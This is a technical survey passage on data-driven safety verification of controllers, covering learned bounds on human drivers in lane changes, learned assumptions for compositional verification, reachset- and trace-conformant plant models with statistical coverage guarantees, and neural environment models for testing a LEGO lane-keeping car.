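The fit covers every recorded action, but new drivers may do something else. Call the probability that a new snapshot falls outside the bound the miss rate. For a single boundary with p features, fitted to N independent positive snapshots, Chen and colleagues derive

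P(miss rate > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, j) · εʲ · (1 − ε)^(N−j), summed over j from 0 to p + 2.

C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from N, so the right-hand side is the probability of at most p + 2 successes in N trials that each succeed with probability ε.

The number of features, p, matters because at most p + 2 positive snapshots touch the boundary and fix its position. A new snapshot can fall outside the boundary only if adding it to the data would make it one of these. With 8 features and 1,000 recorded snapshots, adding a new one gives 1,001, of which at most 10 fix the boundary. The new snapshot is no more likely to be among those 10 than any other, so the miss rate is at most about 1% on average over possible data sets.

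The binomial formula gives the confidence for one particular data set. With 8 features, 1,000 snapshots and ε = 2%, the sum is about 1.0%, so one can be 99% confident that the miss rate is at most 2%. For ε = 1%, the sum is 58%, which leaves only 42% confidence. Lowering the bound to 1% with 99% confidence takes about 2,000 snapshots. With 16 features, the bound from 1,000 snapshots rises to about 3%. Splitting the states into two regions has this effect because it doubles the number of features.

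Chen and colleagues prove a separate, much weaker result for several boundaries. With three boundaries, 8 features and 1,000 snapshots, it cannot guarantee any miss rate with 95% confidence. Adding the bounds for the individual boundaries gives a stronger guarantee. If each boundary misses at most 2% with 99% confidence, all three together miss at most 6% with 97% confidence.

### Two robots and a lane change

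Chen and colleagues first try the method on two simulated robots, where they know the right answer. The controlled robot chases a moving target while trying to stay near the second robot. The specification requires the two robots to stay within communication range of each other. The second robot spirals towards the first, counter-clockwise in the left half of the plane and clockwise in the right half, with some random noise. The verifier uses only recorded positions and velocities, not this rule.

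When the second robot is constrained only by a speed limit, the search easily finds runs in which the robots lose contact. After five rounds, it finds none. The learned bound uses three boundaries in each half of the plane. In the two positions the paper illustrates, it allows spiralling in the correct direction and excludes moving directly away at full speed. The method also had to find the threshold at which the behaviour switches, and it arrived at 0.003, very close to the true value of 0. The whole procedure took about 83 minutes (4,977 seconds) on average.

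In the second study, an automated car changes lanes in front of a human driver. The state consists of the distances between the cars along and across the road, their difference in speed, and the automated car's heading. The specification requires the automated car never to collide, to stay within the road's two lanes, and to complete the lane change within a fixed time. The positive snapshots come from the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a database of more than 50 million miles of ordinary driving. A human driver who slows down only makes the merge safer, so the bound on the driver's behavior reduces to an upper limit on acceleration that depends on the state.

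At every step, the controller plans the whole manoeuvre but carries out only the beginning. It assumes that the other driver's current acceleration will fade exponentially, which Chen and colleagues admit is inaccurate. The inaccuracy does not undermine the verification, because this forecast is part of the controller. During the search, the simulated driver can do anything the learned bound allows, whatever the controller expects, so a poor forecast shows up as failing runs.

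With only physical limits on the driver, the search found runs in which the driver sped up and blocked the merge until time ran out. After four rounds of learning, it found no failing run. When Chen and colleagues then removed the collision constraint from the controller, the search found a crash, so the learned bound was not so tight that any controller would pass. The lane-change study took 29.6 seconds on average. The robot study probably took longer because its search had to choose two velocities in the plane at every moment, instead of one acceleration.

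### From snapshots to whole runs

The 2% miss rate is per snapshot, so the share of runs with at least one miss can be much higher. If a lane change lasts 5 seconds and the car records ten snapshots per second, each run contains 50 snapshots. If misses were independent, 64% of runs would contain at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Misses probably cluster, though, because a driver who accelerates unusually hard does so for more than a tenth of a second. Depending on how misses are spread across runs, anywhere from 2% to 100% of runs could contain one. The verification doesn't cover a run with a miss, though such a run doesn't necessarily end in a crash.

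To guarantee that at most 5% of runs contain a miss, however the misses are distributed across runs, the miss rate per snapshot must be at most 0.1%. Guaranteeing that rate with 8 features takes about 20,000 independent snapshots. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues score each run by its largest prediction error at any moment, so their guarantee applies to whole runs without conversion from a per-snapshot rate. But each recorded encounter then counts as only one data point, however many snapshots it contains.

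The snapshots also have to be independent, and consecutive moments of one drive are not. A thousand snapshots from 20 drives may carry little more information than 20 independent ones. With N = 20 and 8 features, the formula can only show that the miss rate is below about 76%. One way to avoid this problem is to take one random snapshot from each encounter, which the driving database is large enough to allow.

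### Using the same recordings in every round

The binomial formula also assumes that the quantity the fit minimises does not depend on the random sample of real snapshots. Here it does, because the weighted sum includes h at those snapshots. From the second round on, the sum also includes negative snapshots that the search found by exploiting a bound fitted to the same recordings. The counting argument then fails because a real snapshot far from the boundary can still move it.

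Chen and colleagues notice a related problem with the dividing line between regions, which they adjust to fit the data. They suggest finding the line with one batch of recordings and fitting the bound to another. Designers could do something similar for the whole loop by running all the rounds on the first batch, freezing the final bound, and counting how many snapshots in a fresh batch fall outside it. If 1,000 fresh independent snapshots all fall inside, the miss rate is below 0.46% with 99% confidence. The calculation is the same as for test runs without a failure, and it holds for any number of features, boundaries or rounds. If designers change the bound after seeing the result, they need another fresh batch.

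### A search that finds nothing

Chen and colleagues call a controller verified once S-TaLiRo finds no failing run under the learned bound. But S-TaLiRo may have missed one, so the lane-change study tested the implication without proving it.

The loop makes this weakness harder to see because it stops the first time the search finds nothing. A poor search would end the loop sooner, leave a looser bound and still report success. No statistic in the method measures this. The 99% confidence from the binomial formula applies to whether drivers stay inside the bound, not to whether the controller is safe when they do.

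A verifier could compute reachable sets instead of running the search. Chen and colleagues require an explicit formula for the boundary partly so that it can be used in verification. The lane-change controller is harder to handle because it solves an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables at every step, so it has no simple formula to propagate a set through.

### Drivers who never met this controller

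The learned bound does not include the controller, so designers can combine it with a revised controller and run the search again. But the negative snapshots came from the old controller's failures, so the bound will be tight where that controller was vulnerable and may be loose elsewhere. If the revised controller fails under the bound, a few more rounds may tighten it where those failures occur. This takes computing time but no new driving, whereas designers would have to repeat whole runs to measure the revised controller's failure rate.

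This kind of reuse assumes that drivers respond to the new controller as they did to whatever they met in the recordings. In the robot study, Chen and colleagues collected the data with the controller under test already running. In the lane-change study, the recorded drivers were reacting to ordinary traffic. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the general pattern as

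(the model has the property) ∧ (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the real system has the property).

A review of 104 papers on cyber-physical systems collected 423 assumptions. It illustrates its definition of an assumption with "no distribution shift", which means that what the system observes in operation must follow the same distribution as the data used to build the model.

The automated car can break this assumption by driving differently from people. Suppose that merges with less than 10 m to spare make up 1% of the recorded snapshots, because people seldom attempt them. The bound could be wrong for all of them and still have a miss rate below 2%. If the automated car routinely merges this closely, the guarantee can't be relied on for much of its driving.

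Drivers may also respond to things the four state variables leave out, such as an indicator light or the sight of a driverless car. A later section covers traffic models that respond to the car under test. Some changes, such as those in traffic density, road visibility and social norms, have nothing to do with the controller. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists these alongside the interaction between agents.

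Engineers can obtain the right recordings by starting with a controller so cautious that it needs no learned bound. In the merging example, a driver with a physical limit of 4 m/s² could close 32 m in 4 seconds, so a merge that starts more than 37 m ahead is safe whatever the driver does. Engineers could deploy that controller, record how drivers respond to it, learn a bound and then allow slightly closer merges. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues shrink their safety radius in similar steps, with an allowance for each change. *Who Moved My Distribution?* also recalibrates repeatedly as the controller changes, and reports success rates up to 9.6% better than other conformal methods in simulations with two and three agents.

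### Learned assumptions about software

Software verifiers were learning assumptions about a component's surroundings well before anyone applied the idea to drivers. Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003), in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, wanted to check large programs without examining every combined state of their parts. For a program made of components M₁ and M₂, they use a rule with two steps:

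1. M₁ meets the specification whenever its surroundings satisfy an assumption A.
2. M₂ satisfies A.

If both steps succeed, the whole program meets the specification. An algorithm called L* generates a candidate for A as a small automaton, and a model checker, a program that examines every reachable state, tests both steps. If step 1 fails, A permits too much and L* tightens it. If step 2 fails, the model checker runs M₂'s offending behaviour against M₁. If this violates the specification, the program has a bug. Otherwise, A was too strict and L* loosens it. The process always ends, at the latest when A becomes the weakest assumption, which permits exactly the environments in which M₁ meets the specification.

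The small example is a channel in which one component accepts an item and sends it on, and the other outputs it and sends back an acknowledgement. Inputs and outputs must alternate. The first assumption that L* generated let the second component acknowledge an item before outputting it, so the first component could accept another item too early. The next assumption excluded this and passed both steps.

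Cobleigh and colleagues also applied the method to control software for an experimental Mars rover and found that the software violated a property about a shared variable. The largest check covered 464 states, compared with 3,630 for the whole program, but the repeated learning increased the time from 0.5 seconds to 8.6. In later case studies, Pasareanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008) found that checking with learned assumptions could scale significantly better than checking the whole system.

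Chen and colleagues' loop has the same structure, with the automated car as M₁ and the human driver as M₂. S-TaLiRo replaces the model checker in step 1. Step 2 is harder to replace because nobody can run a model checker on a human driver. Chen and colleagues instead require the bound to contain all recorded actions, and they estimate its miss rate, so the result depends heavily on how the recordings were made.

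When step 2 isn't feasible, one can instead check the assumption while the system runs. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, do this for an aircraft that taxis using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. They put the steering logic and the aircraft's motion in M₁ and the camera and network in M₂, then compute the weakest assumption on the sequence of estimates. In the coarsest version, M₁ has 99 states and the assumption only 7, so software can easily monitor the estimates and react when they violate it. The drawback is false alarms, because the assumption must guarantee safety even if the estimates are arbitrarily wrong. For both networks they tested, the probability of violating the assumption approached 1 as runs got longer.

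An automated car could monitor its learned bound in the same way, by measuring the other car's acceleration and abandoning the merge if it exceeds the bound. Designers would then have to verify that abandoning a merge halfway is safe too.

### Prophecies: what a controller needs from any plant

The environment assumption can also become part of the controller's design. Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Universal Safety Controllers*, construct controllers for finite-state systems without knowing the plant in advance. In their running example, the controller must match the plant's yes-or-no output at every step until an outside signal switches off. It must choose its output before seeing the plant's, so no single controller works for every plant.

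Finkbeiner and colleagues solve this by attaching a condition, which they call a prophecy, to each possible output. The controller may output "yes" if the plant is about to output "yes", and "no" if the plant is about to output "no". Formally, a prophecy is the set of plants for which an output is safe in a given state and the controller can stay safe afterwards. Given a model of a particular plant, an algorithm checks which prophecies hold and chooses the outputs accordingly. They prove that the resulting controller is correct for every plant that at least one controller could keep safe. However, they represent the exact prophecies as tree automata, which take a lot of computation to check and are hard to read.

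*Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies* (Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues, 2025) replaces the exact conditions with short formulas learned from example plants. One example is a scheduler that assigns tasks to two processors and must never overload either. The tool, UCLearn, finds the states of an example plant in which each assignment is safe, then looks for a formula that is true in those states and false in the others. Given a plant that reports when each processor is busy, it learns to assign a task to a processor only if that processor is not busy.

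A formula that separates the examples may be wrong for another plant, so for each new plant, UCLearn uses the formulas to choose the controller's outputs and a model checker then verifies the controller together with that plant. If the check fails, UCLearn learns new formulas from that plant. Finkbeiner and colleagues demonstrate this with a plant that reports "busy" only once a processor is overloaded. The old rule would assign tasks to occupied processors, and the model checker catches the error. The new formulas refer to the overload itself and allow an assignment only if it cannot cause an overload at the next step.

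In another test, a robot has to avoid obstacles on a grid. UCLearn learned its formulas from a single two-by-two grid, and they also worked on larger grids. UCLearn was more than ten times faster there than both the exact method and standard synthesis, which builds a controller from scratch for each plant. On a benchmark about granting requests, it was up to eight times faster than standard synthesis.

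A wrong prophecy is less dangerous than a wrong bound on drivers. Chen and colleagues' bound describes how people behave, and if it is false, an unsafe controller can pass verification. A prophecy describes only what the controller needs, and if UCLearn learns a bad one, the model checker rejects the controller and UCLearn has to run another round of learning. But the model checker needs a finite model of each new plant. Engineers can write one down for a pair of processors, but they would have to learn a model of a human driver from recordings, with the same problems of sampling and changed behaviour as in the lane-change study.

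## Learned plant models that enclose every recorded run

A physical plant is easier to bound than a human driver because engineers can usually write down most of its equations and can often choose its inputs while recording. They still have to allow for whatever the equations leave out. The proof for the one-variable loop x⁺ = 0.5x + noise assumed the noise never exceeds 0.1. If the real noise can stay at 0.6, x climbs towards 1.2 and leaves the interval from −1 to 1, even though every step of the proof is valid. A proof about a surrogate system applies to the real one only if the plant model allows every behavior of the real plant.

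Reachset conformance makes this requirement precise. For a given starting state and input sequence, the model has a set of possible outputs at each time step, because its disturbances and measurement errors may take any value in certain sets. The model is reachset-conformant if this set contains every output the real plant could produce at every time step, for every starting state and input sequence. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, describe this condition as necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from the model to the plant. If the model's outputs can never enter a forbidden region, neither can the real plant's.

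Nobody can observe everything a real plant could do, so in practice the model's sets have to contain every recorded measurement. They should also be as small as possible, because a model with huge disturbances would enclose any recording and prove nothing. An older approach fixes the noise limits in advance and then looks for plant parameters that agree with all the data. *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* (Liu, Schürmann and Althoff, 2021) reports that tests of this approach on real robot arms frequently found no such parameters, and engineers had to raise the limits by hand. Reachset-conformant identification calculates the limits from the data instead.

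### Fitting the sets for a linear plant

Write the plant as

x⁺ = A·x + B·u + w, y = C·x + v,

where w is a disturbance and v a measurement error. Both range over zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of line segments, called generators. In one dimension it is an interval, and in two dimensions a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. Adding two zonotopes or multiplying one by a matrix gives another zonotope, so the reachable set has an exact formula. With A, B and C known, the method has four steps:

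1. For each recorded run, calculate the nominal outputs, which are the model's outputs for the same start and inputs with w and v set to zero.
2. Subtract them from the measurements. Because the plant is linear, the deviations that the model allows do not depend on the start or the inputs, so a single set per time step has to contain the deviations from all runs.
3. Write down that set. At step k it is the sum of the error set V and the disturbance set W carried forward through the plant: V + C·W + C·A·W + … + C·Aᵏ⁻¹·W.
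4. Choose the directions of the generators by hand and calculate how long each one must be.

The last step solves for the scaling factors, one per generator. A deviation lies in the set if some disturbances and errors within their limits add up to it. This condition and the total width of the sets are both linear in the scaling factors, so a linear program can find the best factors quickly. Lützow and Althoff extend the method to nonlinear plants, by linearising the model around each nominal run, and to plants with unknown parameters.

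### Three recorded runs

Take the plant x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.5u + w with measurements y = x + v. The unknown limits are W for the size of w and V for the size of v. Suppose engineers have recorded three runs of two steps each, from known starting states:

| Run | Start | Inputs | Nominal outputs | Measured outputs | Deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1, −1 | 0.6, 0.16 | 0.7, 0.2 | +0.1, +0.04 |
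| 2 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.55 | 0.47, 0.395 | −0.03, −0.155 |
| 3 | −1 | 1, 1 | −0.6, −0.16 | −0.54, −0.06 | +0.06, +0.1 |

After one step, the model allows deviations up to W + V. After two steps, the first disturbance has grown by a tenth and a second one has joined it, so the limit is 2.1W + V. The largest recorded deviations are 0.1 and 0.155, which gives

W + V ≥ 0.1 and 2.1W + V ≥ 0.155.

The smallest sets that satisfy both have W = V = 0.05, and their half-widths add up to 0.255. If we attributed all the uncertainty to measurement error, V would have to be 0.155 and the half-widths would add up to 0.31. Attributing it all to disturbances gives W = 0.1 and the same total. The difference can be much larger. In simulations of four systems, Lützow and Althoff found that sets allowing only for additive measurement errors were on average 1.88 times as large as sets that placed the uncertainty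 where it actually acts.

### A real car

Lützow and Althoff also tested the method on EDGAR, an automated research car. Their model has five states (position in two directions, steering angle, speed and heading), and they had noisy measurements of position, steering-wheel angle and speed. They fitted the sets to 84 runs of six time steps each. The resulting limits on the position error are 2.82 in one direction and 1.84 in the other. If these are metres, as seems likely, the model is too loose to prove that the car stays in its lane.

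Lützow and Althoff then checked 304 other runs of ten steps each, and the sets contained 98.9% of the measurements. When the method also had to estimate three parameters of the car, such as its wheelbase, the share fell to 93.6%. Enlarging the fitted sets by a factor of 1.2 raised the two figures to 99.2% and 97.6%. Enclosing all the measurements required a factor of 3, which they attribute to outliers in the data.

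The 98.9% refers to measurements, not runs. If each time step counts as one measurement, about 33 of the 3,040 fell outside, and they could come from as few as 4 runs or as many as 33, which is 11% of all runs. The figure describes only these runs, and the 2024 paper gives no guarantee for new ones.

### Runs that are not in the data

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, supply such a guarantee for a method they call ConfID. The argument is the one behind the miss rate for drivers, with whole runs in place of snapshots. In the example above, runs 1 and 2 fix W and V, and deleting run 3 changes nothing. With d scaling factors, at most d runs can matter, so with n recorded runs

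average coverage ≥ 1 − d/(n + 1),

where coverage is the probability that the model encloses a new run. For two scaling factors and three runs, this is only 50%.

For one particular data set, the confidence comes from the binomial formula for the bounds on drivers, with n runs in place of N snapshots and the sum ending at d − 1. The example would need 130 runs for 95% coverage with 99% confidence. ConfID's pendulum model has five scaling factors, so d = 5. Its coverage after 500 runs is at least 95%, with confidence above 99.9999%. Raising the coverage to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs.

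Chen and colleagues ran into difficulty using the same recordings to fit the bound and to define what the fit minimises. ConfID avoids this by calculating the size of the sets on separately drawn starting states and inputs, for which it needs no measurements.

The formulas held in simulations where the pendulum was 5% longer than the modelled one. Lützow and colleagues fitted the model 2,400 times, each time to a new set of 50 to 200 runs. Coverage fell below the bound for 99% confidence in 5 of these fits, fewer than the 24 that the theory allows.

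More flexible sets need more data to guarantee the same coverage. For a KUKA industrial robot, using a separate generator for every uncertain input would have required at least 24 scaling factors, and 200 runs would have guaranteed an average coverage of only 88%. The researchers reduced the number of factors to 7 by tying some generators together and ruling out other sources of error, which raised the guarantee to about 97%.

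The guarantee assumes that the recorded runs are independent and come from the same distribution as later runs. The authors state that it does not hold when operating conditions change. The robot data were short windows from 34 recorded movements, so the 97% applies to further windows from those movements and not to a new task.

### From the plant to the closed loop

*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a plant model is reachset conformant, the closed-loop model that combines it with the controller is too. The proof proceeds one time step at a time. If the model's sets contain all the real outputs so far, then the commands calculated from those sets using the controller's known rule include the command that the real controller issues. The model encloses the plant's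 response to every command, so its next set contains the next real output, and the same argument applies to the following step.

The proof holds for any controller whose commands depend on earlier outputs, as long as the model encloses the plant for every input the controller might issue.

However, the proof is about sets of possible outputs at each step, and a verifier who forgets this can get a wrong answer. Suppose a plant's first output is +1 or −1 at random. The second output is the command plus the first output in the model, but the command minus the first output in the real plant. For any fixed command, both have the same possible outputs at each step, so the model is reachset-conformant. Now connect a controller whose command is minus the first output. The second output is then always 0 in the model, but +2 or −2 in the real plant.

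The proof avoids this error by giving the controller every combination of outputs in the sets, including combinations that no single run of the model would produce. Here the possible second outputs are −2, 0 and +2, which include the real ones. But the commands then no longer have to oppose the deviation, as also happens when Haesaert and colleagues lump commands and disturbances together. For the plant with W = V = 0.05 and the controller u = −1.2y, the limit on x at each step becomes 1.7 times the previous limit, plus 0.08. Starting from x = 0, the limit exceeds 1 at the fifth step, so the proof of safety fails.

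A stricter relation solves the problem. Trace conformance requires a single run of the model to reproduce the whole sequence of recorded outputs. If the model can reproduce every real sequence, the controller receives the same outputs in both and issues the same commands, so the verifier can substitute the controller's rule directly. The loop becomes

x⁺ = 0.5x + w − 0.6v,

where the last two terms add up to at most 0.08, and x starting from 0 never exceeds 0.16. The limits from the three-run example already meet the stricter condition on the recorded data. Run 2, for instance, is what the model produces with two disturbances of −0.05 and measurement errors of +0.02 and −0.05.

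In ConfID's tests on a simulated quadrotor, models that met the stricter relation, trace conformance, reproduced 97% of new runs, while the reachset-conformant models reproduced none. The trace-conformant models' sets were only about 1% larger, and the models took 1 second to fit instead of 7. If engineers can measure the plant's whole state, they can go further and require the model to enclose each single step from the measured state, but this made the quadrotor's sets about two-thirds larger.

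### Inputs that nobody recorded

The closed-loop proof requires a model that encloses the plant's behavior for every possible command, but the data cover only the recorded commands. In the three runs above, all inputs lie between −1 and 1. If the real actuator could not push harder than that, the recordings would look the same. A new controller with u = −3y would command −3 to correct a deviation of 1. The model predicts that x would move to −0.4, give or take 0.05, but the real plant would move to about 0.6, an error 20 times the disturbance limit.

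A verifier can check for this by calculating which commands the closed loop can issue. With u = −1.2y and starting deviations up to 1, commands can reach 1.26, which is outside the recorded range. If the specification limits starting deviations to 0.78, the commands stay inside it. Staying inside the range is only a minimum requirement for the statistical guarantee. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues require the recorded runs to be exchangeable with the plant's runs in the new loop, which roughly means statistically alike. Changing the controller often breaks this condition.

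Their experiments on a car brake include such a change. The model predicts the brake's pressure and torque from the commanded pressure. They fitted it to six braking runs that differed in temperature and moisture, and its sets also enclosed two further runs. All eight runs used a commanded pressure of 54 bar. With six scaling factors and six runs, the guaranteed average coverage is only 14%, and they acknowledge that a useful guarantee would require many more runs with varied inputs.

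They then doubled the gain of the pressure controller and recorded another run. The pressure built up faster, and the old sets failed to cover part of the run between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. To enclose it, the researchers had to enlarge one disturbance limit from 1.30 to 1.71 and another from 0.27 to 0.73. The old model failed partly because the learned part covered everything from the commanded pressure to the torque, including the pressure controller, so changing the gain changed the system they had modelled. If they had learned a model of the hydraulics alone, they could have inserted the new gain exactly, but they would still have needed recordings of the stronger commands.

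Data recorded under feedback cause a further problem if the method must also find the plant's parameters. If engineers record x exactly under u = −1.2x with no test signal, the recordings again fit every plant with a − 1.2b = 0.5, with the same disturbance limit. Choosing the smallest reachable sets favours a = 0 and b ≈ −0.42 over the true plant, (1.1, 0.5), because disturbances vanish after one step when a = 0. The fitted model would enclose every recorded run, but its input would push x in the wrong direction.

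### Measuring the error instead of enclosing it

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes a different way to limit the gap between a learned model and its environment. A robot or software agent would learn a world model that a model checker can analyse, along with an estimate of the model's abstraction error, which is how far the model's transition probabilities and rewards are from those of the environment.

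A limit on the error in the transition probabilities also limits the error in a verification result. If the model's probability for any event at the next step is always within ε of the true one, the calculated probability of breaking the specification within T steps is off by at most T·ε. For example, if a model checker calculates a failure probability of 1% over 50 steps and ε is 0.1%, the true failure probability is at most 6%. Over 1,000 steps, T·ε reaches 100%, so the bound is no longer useful.

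A probabilistic bound is less sensitive to outliers than an enclosure is, because rare events barely change a probability. EDGAR's sets had to triple in size to include a few odd measurements. But a probabilistic bound can never rule out failure. The learned image models in a later section have neither kind of guarantee.

The calculation also requires ε to hold in every state the controller can reach, which an average over recorded data does not ensure. Delgrange describes current estimates of abstraction error as conservative and often static, because they assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space. In the paper's example, a warehouse delivery robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor finds a shortcut that appears to offer a higher reward. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data contain no forklifts there. As with the close merges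 that people seldom attempt, the model can be completely wrong about the shortcut and still have a small average error.

Delgrange therefore wants agents to estimate the error locally and update the estimate as they collect data, so that the verifier treats the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough evidence about it. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments, so it is still unclear whether such local estimates would be tight enough to certify anything useful.

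## One learned environment for several versions of a lane-keeping controller

Conformant plant models start from equations that engineers already have, and the recordings only determine how large the errors must be. *Environment Imitation* (Shin, Shin and Bae, 2022) instead trains a neural network, without starting equations, to predict how the surroundings of a small robot car respond to steering. The method, ENVI, needs as little as three seconds of recorded driving, and engineers can then connect different versions of the car's lane-keeping software to the network. ENVI does not guarantee that simulated runs enclose the real ones, so its usefulness depends on how closely the two agree, especially for versions of the software that produced none of the training data.

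### Treating the environment as the expert

Shin and colleagues describe the loop with five items, (S, A, π, δ, s₀). S is the set of readings the sensors can produce, A is the set of actions, and s₀ is the first reading. As before, π is the controller, but δ now gives the next reading directly, so it covers the car's motion, the floor and the sensor together.

The real loop M_r and the simulated loop M_v differ only in δ. M_r contains the unknown real function δ_r, and M_v contains the learned one, δ_v. Let ψ(M, φ) be the result of checking a requirement φ on the loop M, such as the average distance from the lane's centre. The aim is to find the δ_v that minimises

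|ψ(M_r, φ) − ψ(M_v, φ)|.

A wrong environment can achieve this for one controller, as the two plants with identical recordings showed. Shin's doctoral thesis on the same method, *Data-Driven Environment Model Generation Using Imitation Learning* (2023), extends the aim to several versions. The goal is to keep the sum of the differences over every controller setting of interest small, using recordings of as few settings as possible.

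ENVI's network predicts the next sensor reading from the last ten readings and the last ten actions, a total of 20 numbers. It needs this history because a single reading is not enough to predict the next one. The robot's colour sensor shows how far it is from the centre of the lane, for instance, but not which way it is heading. Every simulated run therefore has to start from ten real pairs of readings and actions.

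ENVI trains the network by adapting imitation learning, which normally trains software to copy an expert, such as a human driver, using demonstrations of which action the expert takes in each state. ENVI treats the environment as the expert and field-test logs as the demonstrations, so the network learns which reading follows from each history.

The simplest training method is behaviour cloning, which requires only the logs. The network predicts the next reading from each recorded history, and training reduces the difference between the predicted and recorded readings.

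Adversarial imitation adds a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell recorded readings from predicted ones. Training then runs the loop itself:

1. Start from ten recorded pairs.
2. Let the model predict the next reading, and let the discriminator score how real it looks.
3. Give the predicted reading to the controller π, which computes its action.
4. Drop the oldest pair from the history, add the new one, and return to step 2 until the run is as long as the recorded one.
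5. Adjust the model to raise its scores over the run.

ENVI runs the controller during training but does not learn or change any part of it, so the controller can be a black box. The third method combines the first two, training the model both to reduce its one-step error and to raise the discriminator's scores.

### Compounding error

Engineers run the loop during training because small errors can accumulate. Take the plant x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.5u again, and suppose a learned model of it is correct except that every prediction is 0.01 too high. If engineers replay the recorded actions, each step multiplies the existing error by 1.1 and adds another 0.01. The error is 0.01 after one step, 0.021 after two and 0.98 after 25.

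When the controller u = −1.2x is connected, it reacts to the predicted state, so it corrects the model's error along with the deviation. The error at each step is half the previous error plus 0.01, and it never exceeds 0.02. With a gentler version of the controller, u = −0.4x, the factor is 0.9 instead of 0.5, and the error can approach 0.1, five times the limit for the first version. Testing the model with one version therefore doesn't show how accurate it will be with another, even if its one-step error is the same everywhere.

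The one-step error usually varies from place to place. Once a simulated run drifts from the recorded states, the model has to predict from histories unlike its training data, and its errors grow.

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, calculate how fast the damage can grow. They consider a controller that earns a reward of at most 1 in size at each step, over roughly H steps, and bound the error in its predicted total reward:

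behaviour cloning: √2·H²·√ε + 2√2·H²·√g

adversarial imitation: 2√2·H·√ε + 2√2·H²·√g

Here ε is the model's error, and g is the gap between the controller under test and the one that produced the logs. For H = 25, the factor in front of √ε is 884 with behaviour cloning and 71 with adversarial imitation. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of adversarial imitation, because ε is defined differently in the two lines. For behaviour cloning, ε is the error of single predictions from recorded states, while for adversarial imitation it is the mismatch between all the transitions in simulated and real runs, which already includes any drift and is harder to make small.

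Xu and colleagues also tested both methods on three simulated robots, with 20 recorded runs for each. The adversarial models predicted the total reward more accurately on all three. However, the test used the same controller that produced the recordings, so g was zero.

ENVI's adversarial training differs from theirs in that its pseudocode trains the discriminator on single predictions based on recorded histories, although the discriminator later has to score whole simulated runs. The bound that grows only linearly with H therefore doesn't directly apply to ENVI, and the evidence for the method is experimental.

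### A robot on a paper road

Shin and colleagues built a LEGO car that follows the border between a white and a black area on paper. Its colour sensor gives a reading from 0 to 100, with 50 at the border. The controller turns the car by a fixed angle in one direction if the reading is above 50, and by the same angle in the other direction if it is below 50. At exactly 50, the car goes straight. The five versions of the controller differ only in this angle, which is 10°, 20°, 30°, 40° or 50°.

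The researchers recorded 30 logs with each version. Each log lasts one second and contains 25 steps. They drove 100 more real runs with each version for comparison, and simulated 100 runs that began with the first ten pairs of those real runs.

With this controller, predicting 51 instead of 49 reverses the steering, so a simulated run can easily drift out of time with the real one while still looking much like it. The comparison therefore uses eight summary measures of driving instead of the car's position at each moment. They are the number and total duration of periods near the centre and, for each side, the number, total size and total duration of swings too far out. Each measure is scaled between 0 and 1, and the accuracy is 1 minus the average difference between the simulated and real values.

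These are the accuracies after training on three logs, the smallest amount in the study. "Random" is an environment that changes the reading at random, regardless of what the controller does.

| Version tested | Versions in the logs | Random | Behaviour cloning | Adversarial | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 30° | 82.47% | 97.53% | 96.15% | 98.69% |
| 10° | 10°, 30°, 50° | 69.63% | 95.77% | 96.16% | 97.38% |
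| 30° | 10°, 30°, 50° | 82.04% | 97.74% | 96.64% | 98.78% |
| 50° | 10°, 30°, 50° | 80.96% | 97.80% | 97.25% | 98.54% |
| 20° | 10°, 30°, 50° | 79.63% | 97.09% | 97.03% | 98.44% |
| 40° | 10°, 30°, 50° | 81.60% | 97.79% | 96.85% | 98.76% |

In the last two rows, the model is connected to controller versions that produced none of its training data, and it is about as accurate as it is with the versions that did. One model also worked about as well for all three recorded versions as a dedicated model did for the 30° version.

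More logs did not always improve accuracy. With 30 logs, the combined method's accuracy rose to 99.53% for the 40° version but fell to 97.51% for the 20° version, where the purely adversarial method reached 99.21%. The paper doesn't explain the drop, and engineers with no real runs of the 20° version couldn't have known which model to trust.

### How good is 98%?

An environment that ignores the steering scores about 80%, so only the last 20 points of the scale are useful. For the 20° version, the combined model's error is 1.56 points and the random environment's is 20.37. For the 40° version, the errors are 1.24 and 18.40. The combined model still does well, removing about 92% to 93% of the random environment's error.

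The scaling also makes some errors look small. A run of 25 steps can contain at most 13 separate swings to one side. If the count is scaled by that maximum, a model whose count is always one too high loses only about one percentage point of accuracy, because the count is one of eight measures.

A random environment is a weak baseline. A stronger one would use no environment model and would predict the 20° version's results by averaging the real results of the 10° and 30° versions. That average could be close if driving quality changes smoothly with the steering angle. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much of the accuracy comes from learning the environment and how much comes from 20° and 40° lying between recorded settings.

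The starting data also help. Ten of the 25 steps come from a real run of the version under test, so the model has to generate only the remaining 0.6 seconds. If the measures cover the whole run, 40% of it matches by construction, which would raise the random environment's score too. The ten pairs also contain the new version's actual steering, so engineers still have to drive that version for 0.4 seconds to obtain each start. Shin and colleagues point out that this is cheaper than a full field test, which is true when the full test is long, but the full test here lasts one second.

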